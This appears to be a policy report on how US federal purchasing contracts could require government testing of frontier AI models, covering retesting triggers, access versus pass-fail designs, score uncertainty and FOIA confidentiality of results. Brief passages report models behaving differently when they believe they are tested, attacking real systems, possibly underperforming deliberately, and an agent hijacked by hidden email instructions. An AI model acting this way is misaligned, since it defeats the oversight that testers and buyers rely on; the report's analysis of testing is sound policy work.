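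A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or attack a real computer because it thinks the computer is part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that everything is simulated. Good results deserve less confidence. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

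Hacking and chemistry scores are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model that builds a working attack has shown that it can, whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model might still deliberately underperform. A purchasing condition can therefore rely more safely on a demonstrated capability than on good behavior in a short test.

### When should a changed model go back to the testers?

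Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported on 10 September. By 12 November the company had published the system card, its safety and performance report, for Mythos 5.2. A contract that covered only "new models" would invite an argument over whether updates like these counted. It could instead link each kind of change to the tests that the change might affect:

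| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model trained from scratch | Full evaluation |
| Further training of an existing model | Short screening test; full evaluation if its capabilities rise sharply |
| Weaker filters or refusals | Repeat the misuse tests |
| New tools, such as email or internet access | Repeat the hijacking, leak and conduct tests |
| Compressed or cheaper version | Short check that results match the original |
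| New price or screen design | None |

The contract could use CAISI's combined scale to define a sharp rise. If the trigger were a 100-point rise, a model would need a full evaluation once its odds of solving a task were about 1.8 times what they had been. A model that had solved 50 percent of tasks would reach the trigger at about 64 percent. Choosing the number takes judgment, but publishing it would stop developers from deciding for themselves which updates were minor.

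Executive Order 14409 allows an access period of up to 30 days, which suits a major model better than a routine update. A developer that released a new version every week and waited 30 days for each would have four or five versions in testing at any time. On the earlier estimates, CAISI has about 450 staff-weeks a year for testing, and a full evaluation takes 20 staff-weeks. Fully evaluating weekly releases from five developers would take 5,200 staff-weeks a year.

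Using short screening tests for smaller updates makes this more manageable. Suppose that each screening takes one person three days and that each developer releases four major models and eight smaller updates a year. Testing five developers' releases would take 424 staff-weeks a year, which CAISI could only just supply. If each developer released 48 smaller updates instead, the total would rise to 544 staff-weeks, so software would have to do most of the screening.

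The version CAISI tests may also differ from the one the developer releases. A developer might hand over a model on 1 March, keep training it, and give its partners a different version on 31 March. CAISI could repeat a few tests on the final version in the last days of the window, then again through the public interface after launch. Large differences in the results would suggest that CAISI had tested a different model from the one released.

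If CAISI finds a problem, the developer's fix will change the model too. A rule that restarted the 30 days after every change would punish the developer for fixing the problem. CAISI should repeat only the tests that the fix might affect, unless the developer substantially retrained the model.

Even a well-timed test cannot anticipate everything users will do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for shifting the emphasis to gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorization. NIST (2026) made a similar case for AI security when it announced a mathematical proof that it thinks supports continuous monitoring and updating. Under this approach, federal buyers would report incidents to CAISI, which would retest a model after a serious incident even if the developer had changed nothing.

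### A minimal scope and a broad one

A department buying an assistant to summarize documents or draft letters needs fairly few tests, covering hijacking, leaks, resistance to misuse, and accuracy and bias in the work the assistant will do. Testers could use the ordinary interface, with the product configured as employees will use it. They would finish before the department switched the assistant on and repeat the relevant tests after the changes listed above. They would not need access before public release, and GSA's clause already lets agencies do much of this testing. These tests would protect the department but add little to what the government knows about the dangers of new models.

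A broader scope suits an agent that will work on sensitive networks, or a model that many agencies will depend on. It would add tests for hacking, chemical and biological capabilities, and for unauthorized actions and deception. CAISI would get the model up to 30 days before the developer's partners did. CAISI would need a version with the filters off and as few trained refusals as the developer could manage. It would also need the model's reasoning text and records of serious incidents in the company's own tests. CAISI would need to fine-tune the model only if the developer planned to publish the weights. Otherwise, the weights would stay on the developer's servers.

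The hacking and conduct tests are easy to connect to such a purchase, because an agent that can break into computers and sometimes ignores its limits could damage the agency's own network. An agency could justify the chemical and biological tests only by its need for a dependable supply of models, which matters much more for a system used by 50 departments than for one office's letter-writing tool.

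## Should the condition require access or a passing result?

Requiring access is probably the better general rule for dangerous capabilities. Testers cannot yet measure these precisely enough to decide close cases, and some agencies may want a model because it is good at hacking. A pass requirement makes more sense for product security, where a bad result means the product could harm the agency that buys it.

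### The two designs

Under an access-only condition, a developer qualifies by giving CAISI the access the contract specifies on time, however badly its model does in testing. The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act works this way too.

Under a pass-fail condition, the model's results must also meet a set standard. The contract therefore has to specify the tests, the passing threshold and who applies it. It should also state what a developer can do after failing.

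Here, "pass/fail" refers only to the model's results. Procurement lawyers use the term more broadly. Tillipman applies it to any minimum requirement for award, including one that a vendor meets just by taking part in testing.

### Four designs in between

Suppose CAISI finds that an email with hidden instructions can make an AI agent forward an employee's files. Under an access-only condition, the developer has done its part, and an agency could buy the agent without hearing about the problem. A strict pass-fail condition would bar the sale. The designs between them would have these effects:

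| Design | What happens after the finding |
|---|---|
| Access plus a duty to answer | The developer tells CAISI in writing what it will fix and why it will leave the rest |
| Results shown to the buyer | The agency reads the finding and decides whether to buy |
| Limits on particular uses | The agency can use the agent to summarize documents but cannot connect it to email |
| Delay with a deadline | The developer waits until CAISI finishes or a fixed period ends, then may release the agent unchanged |

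A contract could combine several of these. The duty to answer imposes little burden, and a developer would hesitate to state in writing that it will not fix a serious flaw. Showing results to the buyer leaves the decision with the agency that bears the risk, although a small agency might need CAISI's help to interpret them. Limits on use work well against hijacking and leaks but do little about a model that could help a terrorist, because the terrorist would not be using the agency's copy.

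### OpenAI's evaluation with a deadline

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 is the most complete proposal for a delay with a deadline. Khan annotated it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI proposes a federal law, but an agency could write much the same rule into a contract.

OpenAI's blueprint would first have Congress give CAISI legal authority, funding, flexible hiring powers and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate them before public release. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law for any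 reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan objects that this gate works only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test, so more models would be released untested when CAISI was busiest. She thinks "mandatory" testing would be close to "advisory" under this arrangement, which she describes as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A developer that ignored a warning would risk bad publicity and, if severe harm followed, liability, but neither would undo a biological attack. She suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, though she grants that not wanting a single government censor between a company and its release is legitimate.

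The earlier estimates support her argument, since they imply that CAISI could finish only two evaluations in four weeks. If four models arrived together, two could be released untested. A two-week extension would give CAISI time to test a third, and a four-week extension would give it time to test all four if no others arrived meanwhile.

OpenAI could reply that its mandate would not start until CAISI had the capacity. But the blueprint does not specify who would decide that, so the mandate might never start if CAISI stayed underfunded. Even if a fully staffed CAISI produced a finding every time, whether the finding changed anything would still depend on publicity, liability and the developer's own judgment.

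The deadline also gives developers a reason to be slow. A company that took a week to answer each question could use up most of the testing period. That period should start only when CAISI has working access, and pause whenever CAISI is waiting on the developer.

A contract could also treat release and purchase separately. If CAISI hadn't finished testing by the deadline, the developer could release the model and agencies could begin using it for routine work, but sensitive uses would wait until testing was complete. This would limit the developer's losses from government delays without treating an unfinished test as a passing result.

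### The case for requiring only access

Methods for measuring AI systems are still immature. When CAISI published its draft guidance on automated tests in January, NIST conceded that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Khan points out that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft that draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, warns that accuracy alone is not enough. It cites a growing number of field reports that AI agents' real-world results do not match their benchmark scores.

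These are good reasons not to bar a model for narrowly missing a limit, but weaker reasons to ignore a gross failure, such as readily giving a novice complete instructions for making a nerve agent.

A pass-fail limit could also make developers less candid. A developer usually wants testers to get the best out of its model and tells them how. If it could lose a contract over a high hacking score, it would want a low one, and could get it by supplying poor settings or leaving out useful advice. A contract can require cooperation, but CAISI would have trouble proving that a developer's help was half-hearted.

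Requiring a pass could also cause longer delays than requiring access. A developer that failed would have to fix the model and wait for another test, whereas access can end on a fixed date. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that President Trump postponed signing the draft of Executive Order 14409 in May because he feared it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. That fear was exaggerated, because the draft was voluntary, but it would apply with more force to a pass requirement.

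Many opponents of approval also oppose anything close to licensing. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would probably punish politically disfavoured companies, and that the risk is especially high because AI can create expressive content. According to Görgen, former White House AI adviser David Sacks worried that even voluntary reviews might become mandatory. An access-only condition gives officials fewer chances to favour particular companies, since they never decide whether a model is good enough.

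The government can still block models without a formal pass-fail rule. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the June export controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Anthropic could no longer offer two models, even though it had not failed any published test. A developer might prefer a known standard to controls like these.

### Hassett's comparison with drug approval

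On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on testing. He said models that might create vulnerabilities would be released once they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). Other officials, including Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). By July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was telling the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

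Hassett's standard would be stricter than the one for drugs. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use if the benefits outweigh the risks, and many approved drugs have dangerous side effects. A general-purpose model has no defined use, so testers would have to judge it across everything anyone might ask it to do. They would also have to work much faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation, whereas Executive Order 14409 allows at most 30 days.

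Görgen's objection is about accountability. The FDA is a civilian regulator that Congress created. It must seek public comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft order, by contrast, would have had the NSA evaluate models in secret. A pass-fail condition run by CAISI could be more open, but CAISI would still lack the FDA's legal foundation.

### The case for requiring a pass

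In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Amodei argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aeroplanes. He previously favoured transparency rules because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and a law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview proved that the risks were real.

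Brad Carson's proposed "greenlight" would apply a similar idea to federal contracts. The argument for it is that a test protects no one if CAISI finds a serious danger and the agency buys the model anyway. If the condition required only access, a developer could hand over every model on time, ignore every recommendation and remain a supplier in good standing.

Defenders of access can reply that test findings sometimes affect a release even without a formal veto. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 by about two weeks at the government's request, under a voluntary system. But that depended on the company's goodwill, and it might have refused if a rival were about to launch. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. That motive would not make Anthropic's argument wrong, but it would be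 a good reason to check which companies could afford to meet its standard.

A bigger difficulty is that Amodei wants the government to have power over releases, which a contract would not give it. Requiring a passing result for federal contracts would involve nearly all the measurement problems of a licence but provide much less protection.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) is more cautious than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It sets out options for a government agency that could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. In one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. It would need to show one of the following:

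- the developer had not completed or published the required reports
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working

Anthropic's rule on time and access is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if the evaluation was unfinished, while under Anthropic's plan an evaluation cut short could be grounds for penalties, even if the evaluator had found nothing wrong.

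### How reliably can a score sort models?

Suppose a contract excludes any model that can complete at least half of a certain kind of hacking task. CAISI picks 100 independent tasks at random, and the model completes 45. The model seems to have passed, but it might have completed 50 or more of another 100 tasks.

The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample, is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 35 to 55 percent. The model's true success rate could easily be on either side of the limit.

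If CAISI used 400 tasks and the model completed 180, the score would still be 45 percent, but the interval would shrink to about 40.1 to 49.9 percent, which only just excludes the limit. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks. Distinguishing a model with a true rate of 49 percent from one at 50 percent would take about 9,600 tasks.

CAISI could also move the failing score. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision for two models, one truly 5 points below the limit and one 5 points above:

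| Tasks and rule | Model at 45% wrongly fails | Model at 55% wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, fail at 50 or more | 18% | 13% |
| 100 tasks, fail at 60 or more | 0.2% | 82% |
| 100 tasks, fail at 41 or more | 82% | 0.2% |
| 400 tasks, fail at 200 or more | 2.5% | 2% |

With only 100 tasks, CAISI can nearly eliminate either false failures or false passes, but only by allowing many of the other. The choice depends on whom each mistake would harm. A false failure loses the developer a sale and may leave the agency with a worse product. A false pass could hurt people who had no part in the contract, such as patients at a hospital that hackers shut down. Developers will complain about false failures, while the victims of a false pass may never learn that a test was involved, so CAISI would probably face more pressure to be lenient than strict.

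The FRONTIER Act offers one way to give outside assessors their own reason to avoid false passes. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make.

A more sensible rule for 100 tasks would be to pass models that score 40 or less, fail those that score 60 or more, and give the rest, including the model that scored 45, more tasks.

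All these figures assume the tasks are independent. If CAISI wrote four versions of each of 100 tasks, a model that solved one version would probably solve the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the resulting 400 tasks would provide only as much information as about 160 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 37 to 53 percent.

A February 2026 NIST report, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across all similar tasks. Each needs its own estimate of uncertainty. An agency worried about attackers needs the second, because attackers will not limit themselves to CAISI's questions. In a study of 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST found that a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty can estimate this uncertainty more efficiently. That could help CAISI learn more from a small test, but a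 verdict that depended on one or two points would still be unreliable.

### When a high score is a reason to buy

In a hijacking test, the buyer and the public want the same result, because a model that resists attacks is safer for everyone. A hacking test is different because the same systems may strengthen cyber defences and make sophisticated attacks easier to carry out, a tension in the government's policy that Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes.

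An agency that wants to find flaws in its own network before foreign spies do should want the model with the highest hacking score. The 50 percent limit would require it to choose a weaker one. The excluded model would stay on the market, so attackers might use it against an agency that was not allowed to use it for defence.

Executive Order 14409 treats high scores as both a warning and a reason to use a model. Tillipman describes the designation of a "covered frontier model" as a risk label, not a seal of approval. But the order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help other agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get cyber tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A contract that treated "covered" as a failing grade would conflict with the order's plan to distribute these models.

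A better standard would consider the risk that remains after safeguards. The same powerful model might be acceptable for a security team that logs every action and works on an isolated network, but unacceptable in a public chatbot with weak filters. The remaining risk is harder to judge than a score, but much closer to what the agency needs to know.

Contracts could therefore require models to pass tests for hijacking and leaks, with a passing threshold suited to the product's use. For hacking, chemistry and biology, they could require only that developers give CAISI access to test the model. If those tests revealed a serious danger, the developer would have to respond to the finding, and the purchasing agency would see it before deciding how to use the model.

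### Secret limits and a supplier's appeal

Developers cannot plan for a threshold they do not know. Officials share the classified threshold for covered models with developers only "as appropriate". In August, Axios reported that companies wanted to know early whether models in development were likely to be covered. Keeping the threshold secret is tolerable when crossing it leads only to voluntary early access, but would be much harder to defend if a supplier that crossed it lost its contracts.

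Publishing the whole test could let developers game it. Tillipman expects them to do so almost immediately if a benchmark reveals its prompts, attack methods or detailed scoring. Developers usually game a benchmark to raise their score, but a developer facing a limit on hacking ability would want a lower one. It could train the model to refuse or fail the published tasks while keeping the underlying skill. New tasks would help expose this, but they might be easier or harder than the old ones, so CAISI would need to run some older models on each new set and adjust the limit to match.

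Tillipman's plan for a public standard with a classified annex would help with both problems. For example, CAISI could announce that a model fails if it takes over a simulated company network in more than half of its attempts, but keep the network's design secret. Developers would then know what they had to prevent.

A supplier would currently have poor means of appeal because Executive Order 14409 gives developers no enforceable rights. Tillipman thinks a supplier could use an ordinary procurement challenge to contest the published terms of a purchase or a decision to exclude a bidder, but not necessarily the classified benchmark behind them. The options Anthropic lists include requiring the government to go to court before imposing a penalty, holding equally capable models to the same standard, and giving developers fast judicial review.

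Even a fast court case may take longer than the purchase, so the contract should give the developer a quicker way to contest a failing result before going to court. CAISI would give the developer the model's score, the margin of error and the reasons the model failed. The developer could then ask a different team to retest the model on new tasks. Someone with a security clearance who works for neither CAISI nor the NSA could check any classified part.

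The contract would also have to prevent developers from retaking the test until they passed by chance. In the earlier example, a model with a true rate of 55 percent had a 13 percent chance of wrongly passing one 100-task test. If the developer could take three tests and keep the best result, that chance would rise to about 35 percent. If CAISI instead scored all 300 tasks together, the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

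## Would existing law keep test results confidential?

Existing law would protect most of what a developer gives CAISI, but perhaps not what CAISI learns from its own tests. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal agency must release its records to anyone who asks unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4, which protects business secrets, covers only information that came from outside the government. A score that CAISI's staff gave a model for its hacking ability does not obviously qualify.

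By the end of an evaluation, CAISI could hold:

- the developer's documents, including details of how it trained the model and the results of its own tests
- login credentials for the model or, less often, a copy of its weights
- the prompts that CAISI's testers wrote and the model's outputs
- the scores
- CAISI's written judgments, such as a finding that the safeguards are too weak

FOIA applies only to records that an agency has created or obtained. If a model's weights stay on the developer's servers, CAISI has no copy to release. The developer can cancel CAISI's login credentials when the test ends.

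### What Exemption 4 covers

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets. It also protects "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". The Department of Justice's guide to the exemption explains how courts have read each part. The D.C. Circuit's decisions matter most, because a requester can always sue in Washington.

That court defines a trade secret narrowly, as a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making a product. Training methods clearly fit, and weights probably do. In 2001 the court held that airbags' features and performance were not trade secrets, because they described the finished product and not how the manufacturer made it. A model's hacking score also describes how a finished product performs, so a developer would have to show instead that it was confidential commercial information.

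Information is usually commercial if the company has a business interest in it. But the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that the information itself must be commercial, and that commercial harm from disclosure is not enough. A district court has held the same of reputational harm. A model's chemistry score would probably count as commercial, since it describes a product for sale. A transcript in which the model lies to its testers might not, if the developer's only real objection were embarrassment.

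Under a June 2019 Supreme Court decision, "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret, which does not depend on competitive harm. The case began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each participating store received from the food stamp programme. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. Lower courts ordered it to release those too, because it had not shown that disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm, as a test dating from 1974 required. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three, as SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* records.

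The owner must therefore keep the information private. The Court did not decide whether the government must also have promised to keep it private, because the Agriculture Department had made that promise. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) noted that the Court had not defined the exact boundaries of its test. Since then, the federal district court in Washington has treated a missing promise as one factor among several, while some other courts have assumed, without deciding, that the exemption requires a promise.

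The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* advises agencies that information a company keeps private is confidential even if the government gave no sign of whether it would publish it. If the government indicated that it would publish the information, the company normally loses the protection. A testing contract should therefore promise confidentiality expressly and list any results that CAISI will publish. But the protection covers only information "obtained from a person", and a promise cannot make the government's own work qualify.

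Courts also look at whether a company restricts access to its records, marks them as confidential and requires nondisclosure agreements. Developers guard weights and training data closely, but they publish many test scores when they launch a model, so a developer would have trouble claiming that it normally keeps such scores private. It could still make that claim about scores from a version without safeguards that it never sells.

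### Would a mandate weaken the protection?

Before 2019, a testing condition could have considerably weakened the confidentiality of test results. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a case about safety reports from a nuclear industry group, the D.C. Circuit held that information a company supplied voluntarily was confidential if the company did not normally make it public. The older test of competitive harm still applied to information that a company had to supply. Under that rule, a developer that had been sharing records with CAISI voluntarily might have lost the benefit of the easier test once a contract required the same records.

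The Supreme Court rejected this distinction in the food-stamp case because it saw no good reason to give one word two such different meanings. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies to stop applying the competitive harm test. The district court in Washington now asks whether the company customarily keeps the information private, even if the company was required to hand it over.

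A mandate could still weaken confidentiality somewhat. When the government requires information, it often promises nothing in return, and a court might count that against the developer. Agencies must also generally foresee harm from disclosure before they withhold a record. Judges in Washington have looked for genuine harm to a company's business that would discourage others from sharing similar information. CAISI could easily make that argument about voluntary testing. The argument would be harder if companies had to share the information anyway, although under a contract condition they could still refuse and give up their federal sales.

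### When the government writes the record

Two older cases suggest different answers on whether Exemption 4 covers test results. In 1969 Consumers Union sought the Veterans Administration's tests of hearing aids. A federal court in New York held that Exemption 4 did not cover the data, because government staff had done the tests with their own expertise and equipment and only the hearing aids had come from outside the government. But in 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that Agriculture Department inspectors' observations of the weight, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins counted as information from the company.

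A developer would compare a model's outputs to the raisins, because CAISI only records what the company's product is like. A requester would argue that CAISI designs the tasks, runs them and judges the answers, as the government did with the hearing aids. Scores seem closer to the hearing-aid case. The outputs are harder to classify, especially when they come from the developer's own servers.

The D.C. Circuit gave a more useful test after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested the records the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had relied on when it allowed the aircraft to fly again. The agency found more than 100 documents and withheld or redacted most of them. Four contained the agency's own comments, and Flyers Rights argued that Exemption 4 should protect them only where they repeated or summarized Boeing's information.

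The court disagreed. Judge Tatel (2023) explained in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* that the exemption can cover an agency's analysis if releasing it would reveal what the company supplied. The FAA had shown that releasing its comments would reveal Boeing's technical data and methods of proving compliance. The agency still had to release whatever it could reasonably separate from the exempt material. It released two of the four documents with redactions and withheld the other two in full.

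Suppose a journalist requests a CAISI report that includes these sentences:

> The developer trained the model on 40,000 solved hacking exercises.
>
> The model completed 18 of the 32 steps in our simulated attack.
>
> The filter failed because, as the developer explained, it checks only English text.

CAISI could withhold the sentence about training, because the developer supplied that fact. It could probably release the words "The filter failed" and black out the explanation. CAISI measured the number of steps, 18, itself, so Exemption 4 probably would not cover that number unless it revealed something the developer had supplied. If the developer had run the same attack and reported 18 steps to CAISI, the exemption could cover the number.

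General promises of openness would not change this. Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen", but Tatel found this too vague to waive protection for particular documents. Flyers Rights also argued that Boeing's methods of compliance had become part of the FAA's "secret law". The court disagreed because the methods applied only to Boeing's aircraft and bound nobody else. A pass mark that CAISI applied to every federal supplier would look much more like law, so the government would have trouble keeping it secret unless it was classified.

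Exemption 5, which covers agencies' internal deliberations, could protect CAISI's drafts and its advice to a purchasing agency. It generally does not protect plain facts or the final reasons for a decision. It also includes a limited privilege for commercial information that the government generates before awarding a contract. That privilege exists to protect the government's bargaining position, so the reason for it largely disappears after the award. Exemption 5 belongs to the government, so a developer could not stop CAISI from waiving it.

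Existing law is particularly weak at protecting unclassified test questions. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information obtained from outside the federal government, so it could cover questions written by Scale AI but not those written by CAISI. In 2011 the Supreme Court also stopped agencies from using the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold other sensitive material. CAISI would need another legal basis for withholding its own private questions, and releasing them would spoil the test for later models.

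### Would a research agreement solve the problem?

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) could close much of this gap. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to joint research. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids disclosure of the partner's confidential business information. It also lets the laboratory's director withhold research results for up to five years, even from FOIA requests, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. CAISI could therefore withhold a score that its own staff produced.

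This protection for results is optional. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend it to a total of 30 years, but only if the information could reasonably take that long to commercialize. A reactor design is more likely to meet that condition than a model's score on a hacking test. Five years would usually be enough for a score, because few models stay near the frontier that long.

The developers' agreements with CAISI are probably not CRADAs, although their unpublished text could show otherwise. NIST described the 2024 agreements as memoranda of understanding and, in its bulletin on the May 2026 ones, called them only "agreements". Scale's partnership with CAISI, which produced DualChem, is a CRADA, according to FedScoop. An agreement's title does not determine whether it is a CRADA, because the statute defines a CRADA by what the parties contribute and why.

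If GSA put all the testing terms in its own contract with a supplier, the CRADA rule would not apply, because the definition of a CRADA excludes procurement contracts. GSA could instead require the developer to sign a separate CRADA with CAISI. This could work because the definition does not exclude partners who join under commercial pressure. A requester might still argue that a routine check of a product for sale is purchasing, not research. That argument would be stronger for a standard hijacking test than for joint work on a new way to measure biological risk.

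### Penalties, warnings and lawsuits

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose business secrets without legal authority. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their jobs. The D.C. Circuit reads the Act as covering at least everything in FOIA's Exemption 4, so CAISI generally could not choose to publish a developer's confidential documents.

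The Act also mentions information that officials learn from their own examinations, which might include test results. That wording could deter a tester from leaking a score. But if no FOIA exemption covered the score, the Act would not prevent its release in response to a request, because FOIA itself would authorize the release.

The Act generally does not cover employees of a private assessor, and it does not clearly cover a tester who has left the government to return to industry. If CAISI relied on outside assessors or temporary staff, it would need strong nondisclosure agreements as well.

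A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify a company when someone requests its confidential commercial information. The company can object, and the agency must notify it again before releasing the records over its objection. In the Boeing case, the FAA accepted most of the company's objections. Boeing withdrew the others, and the FAA released the material those objections covered.

If an agency rejects a company's objection to disclosure, the company can bring a "reverse FOIA" suit (Castellano 2022, *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader*). The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a court to set aside an agency's decision to release records if the release would violate the Act.

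These procedures protect companies that submitted information, so a developer might get no warning before CAISI released a score that CAISI had produced itself. A simple contract term could fix this by requiring CAISI to notify the developer before releasing any record about the developer's model.

### Bids and classified tests

A separate statute bars agencies from releasing contractors' competitive proposals under FOIA. If a developer put its CAISI results in a bid, the statute would protect that copy but not CAISI's own. It stops applying to any part of the proposal that the agency incorporates into the final contract, so the test report would lose this protection if the agency attached all of it to the contract.

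Classification offers much stronger protection. FOIA's Exemption 1 covers records, whoever wrote them, that officials have properly classified under an executive order. A score on the NSA's secret hacking benchmark would almost certainly qualify, and so might detailed findings about chemical weapons. But officials may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and they may not classify it to spare a company embarrassment. A finding that an assistant gives inaccurate answers about tax forms would rarely meet that standard.

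Classification would also keep results from many of the people who need them, including contracting officers without clearances and most of the developer's engineers.

### What requesters have sought so far

No lawsuit over CAISI's test results appears to have reached a court, so nobody knows how a judge would treat them. The closest known dispute is Protect Democracy's suit over the White House's unpublished testing framework, which concerns the government's procedures rather than a model's scores.

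In March 2025 the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for AI Safety Institute records that contained words such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". It also asked for the institute's communications with members of its research consortium that used those words. The request covered January 2023 to January 2025. The group cited concern about government influence over private AI models and did not ask for test results.

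The developers' agreements may be easier to obtain than the results. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that a NIST spokesperson refused to share the memoranda with a reporter because of "commercial sensitivities". That explanation might not be enough to withhold them in a FOIA case. A federal court in New York held in 2016 that contract terms the government had negotiated did not come from the contractors. But the Department of Justice's *Smolen v. FAA* (2023) summarizes a case about draft memoranda in which the court asked who had first supplied the information, regardless of who wrote the document. NIST could therefore probably withhold a developer's technical details, but it would have a weaker claim to withhold ordinary terms, such as how either side can end the agreement.

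### What could CAISI publish?

The case for disclosure is strong because outsiders would need to see some of CAISI's results to discover whether it had overlooked a serious danger or treated a favoured company leniently. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, in the Michigan Law Review, uses the example of the 737 MAX to argue that companies' submissions can educate the public about safety risks and about whether agencies are doing their jobs.

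Purchasing agencies and Congress need more detail than the public does, and they can receive test results that are withheld from the public. CAISI can share results with a purchasing agency without releasing them under FOIA if its agreement with the developer allows it. FOIA's exemptions also don't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, although agencies may still resist its requests.

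Publishing too much would help attackers and competitors. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness, and even the name of an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans. Most of these problems depend on timing or detail, so CAISI could publish a useful account of nearly every evaluation:

| Record | Protection from FOIA | What CAISI could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's documents | Strong if the developer keeps them private | Only what the developer agrees to release |
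| Login credentials and weights | Strong | Nothing |
| CAISI's unclassified prompts | Weak without a CRADA | The subjects tested and a few retired questions |
| Model outputs | Uncertain | Harmless examples, but no working attacks or weapons instructions |
| CAISI's unclassified scores | Probably weak without a CRADA | Scores and margins of error after the model's release |
| CAISI's written judgments | Strong for drafts and company secrets, weaker for final conclusions | Main conclusions and the developer's response, after it fixes any dangerous flaw |
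| Classified records | Strong | An unclassified summary |

CAISI's 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 followed much of this pattern. A contract could require a similar report within, say, 30 days of release, with a longer delay for flaws the developer had not yet fixed. That delay should have a limit, or a developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never fixing the flaw.

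## Which confidentiality statutes could Congress copy?

Congress could settle most of the uncertainty about the confidentiality of CAISI's test results by passing a law that exempts them from FOIA, as it has done for other kinds of sensitive information. Three existing laws mainly encourage companies to share information voluntarily, so they are a poor fit for testing that a contract requires. A fourth, on toxic chemicals, covers information that companies must submit, and it leaves much of the safety data open to the public.

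### How Exemption 3 works

FOIA's Exemption 3 covers records that another federal statute protects. That statute must leave the agency no choice about withholding the records, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of record to withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3.

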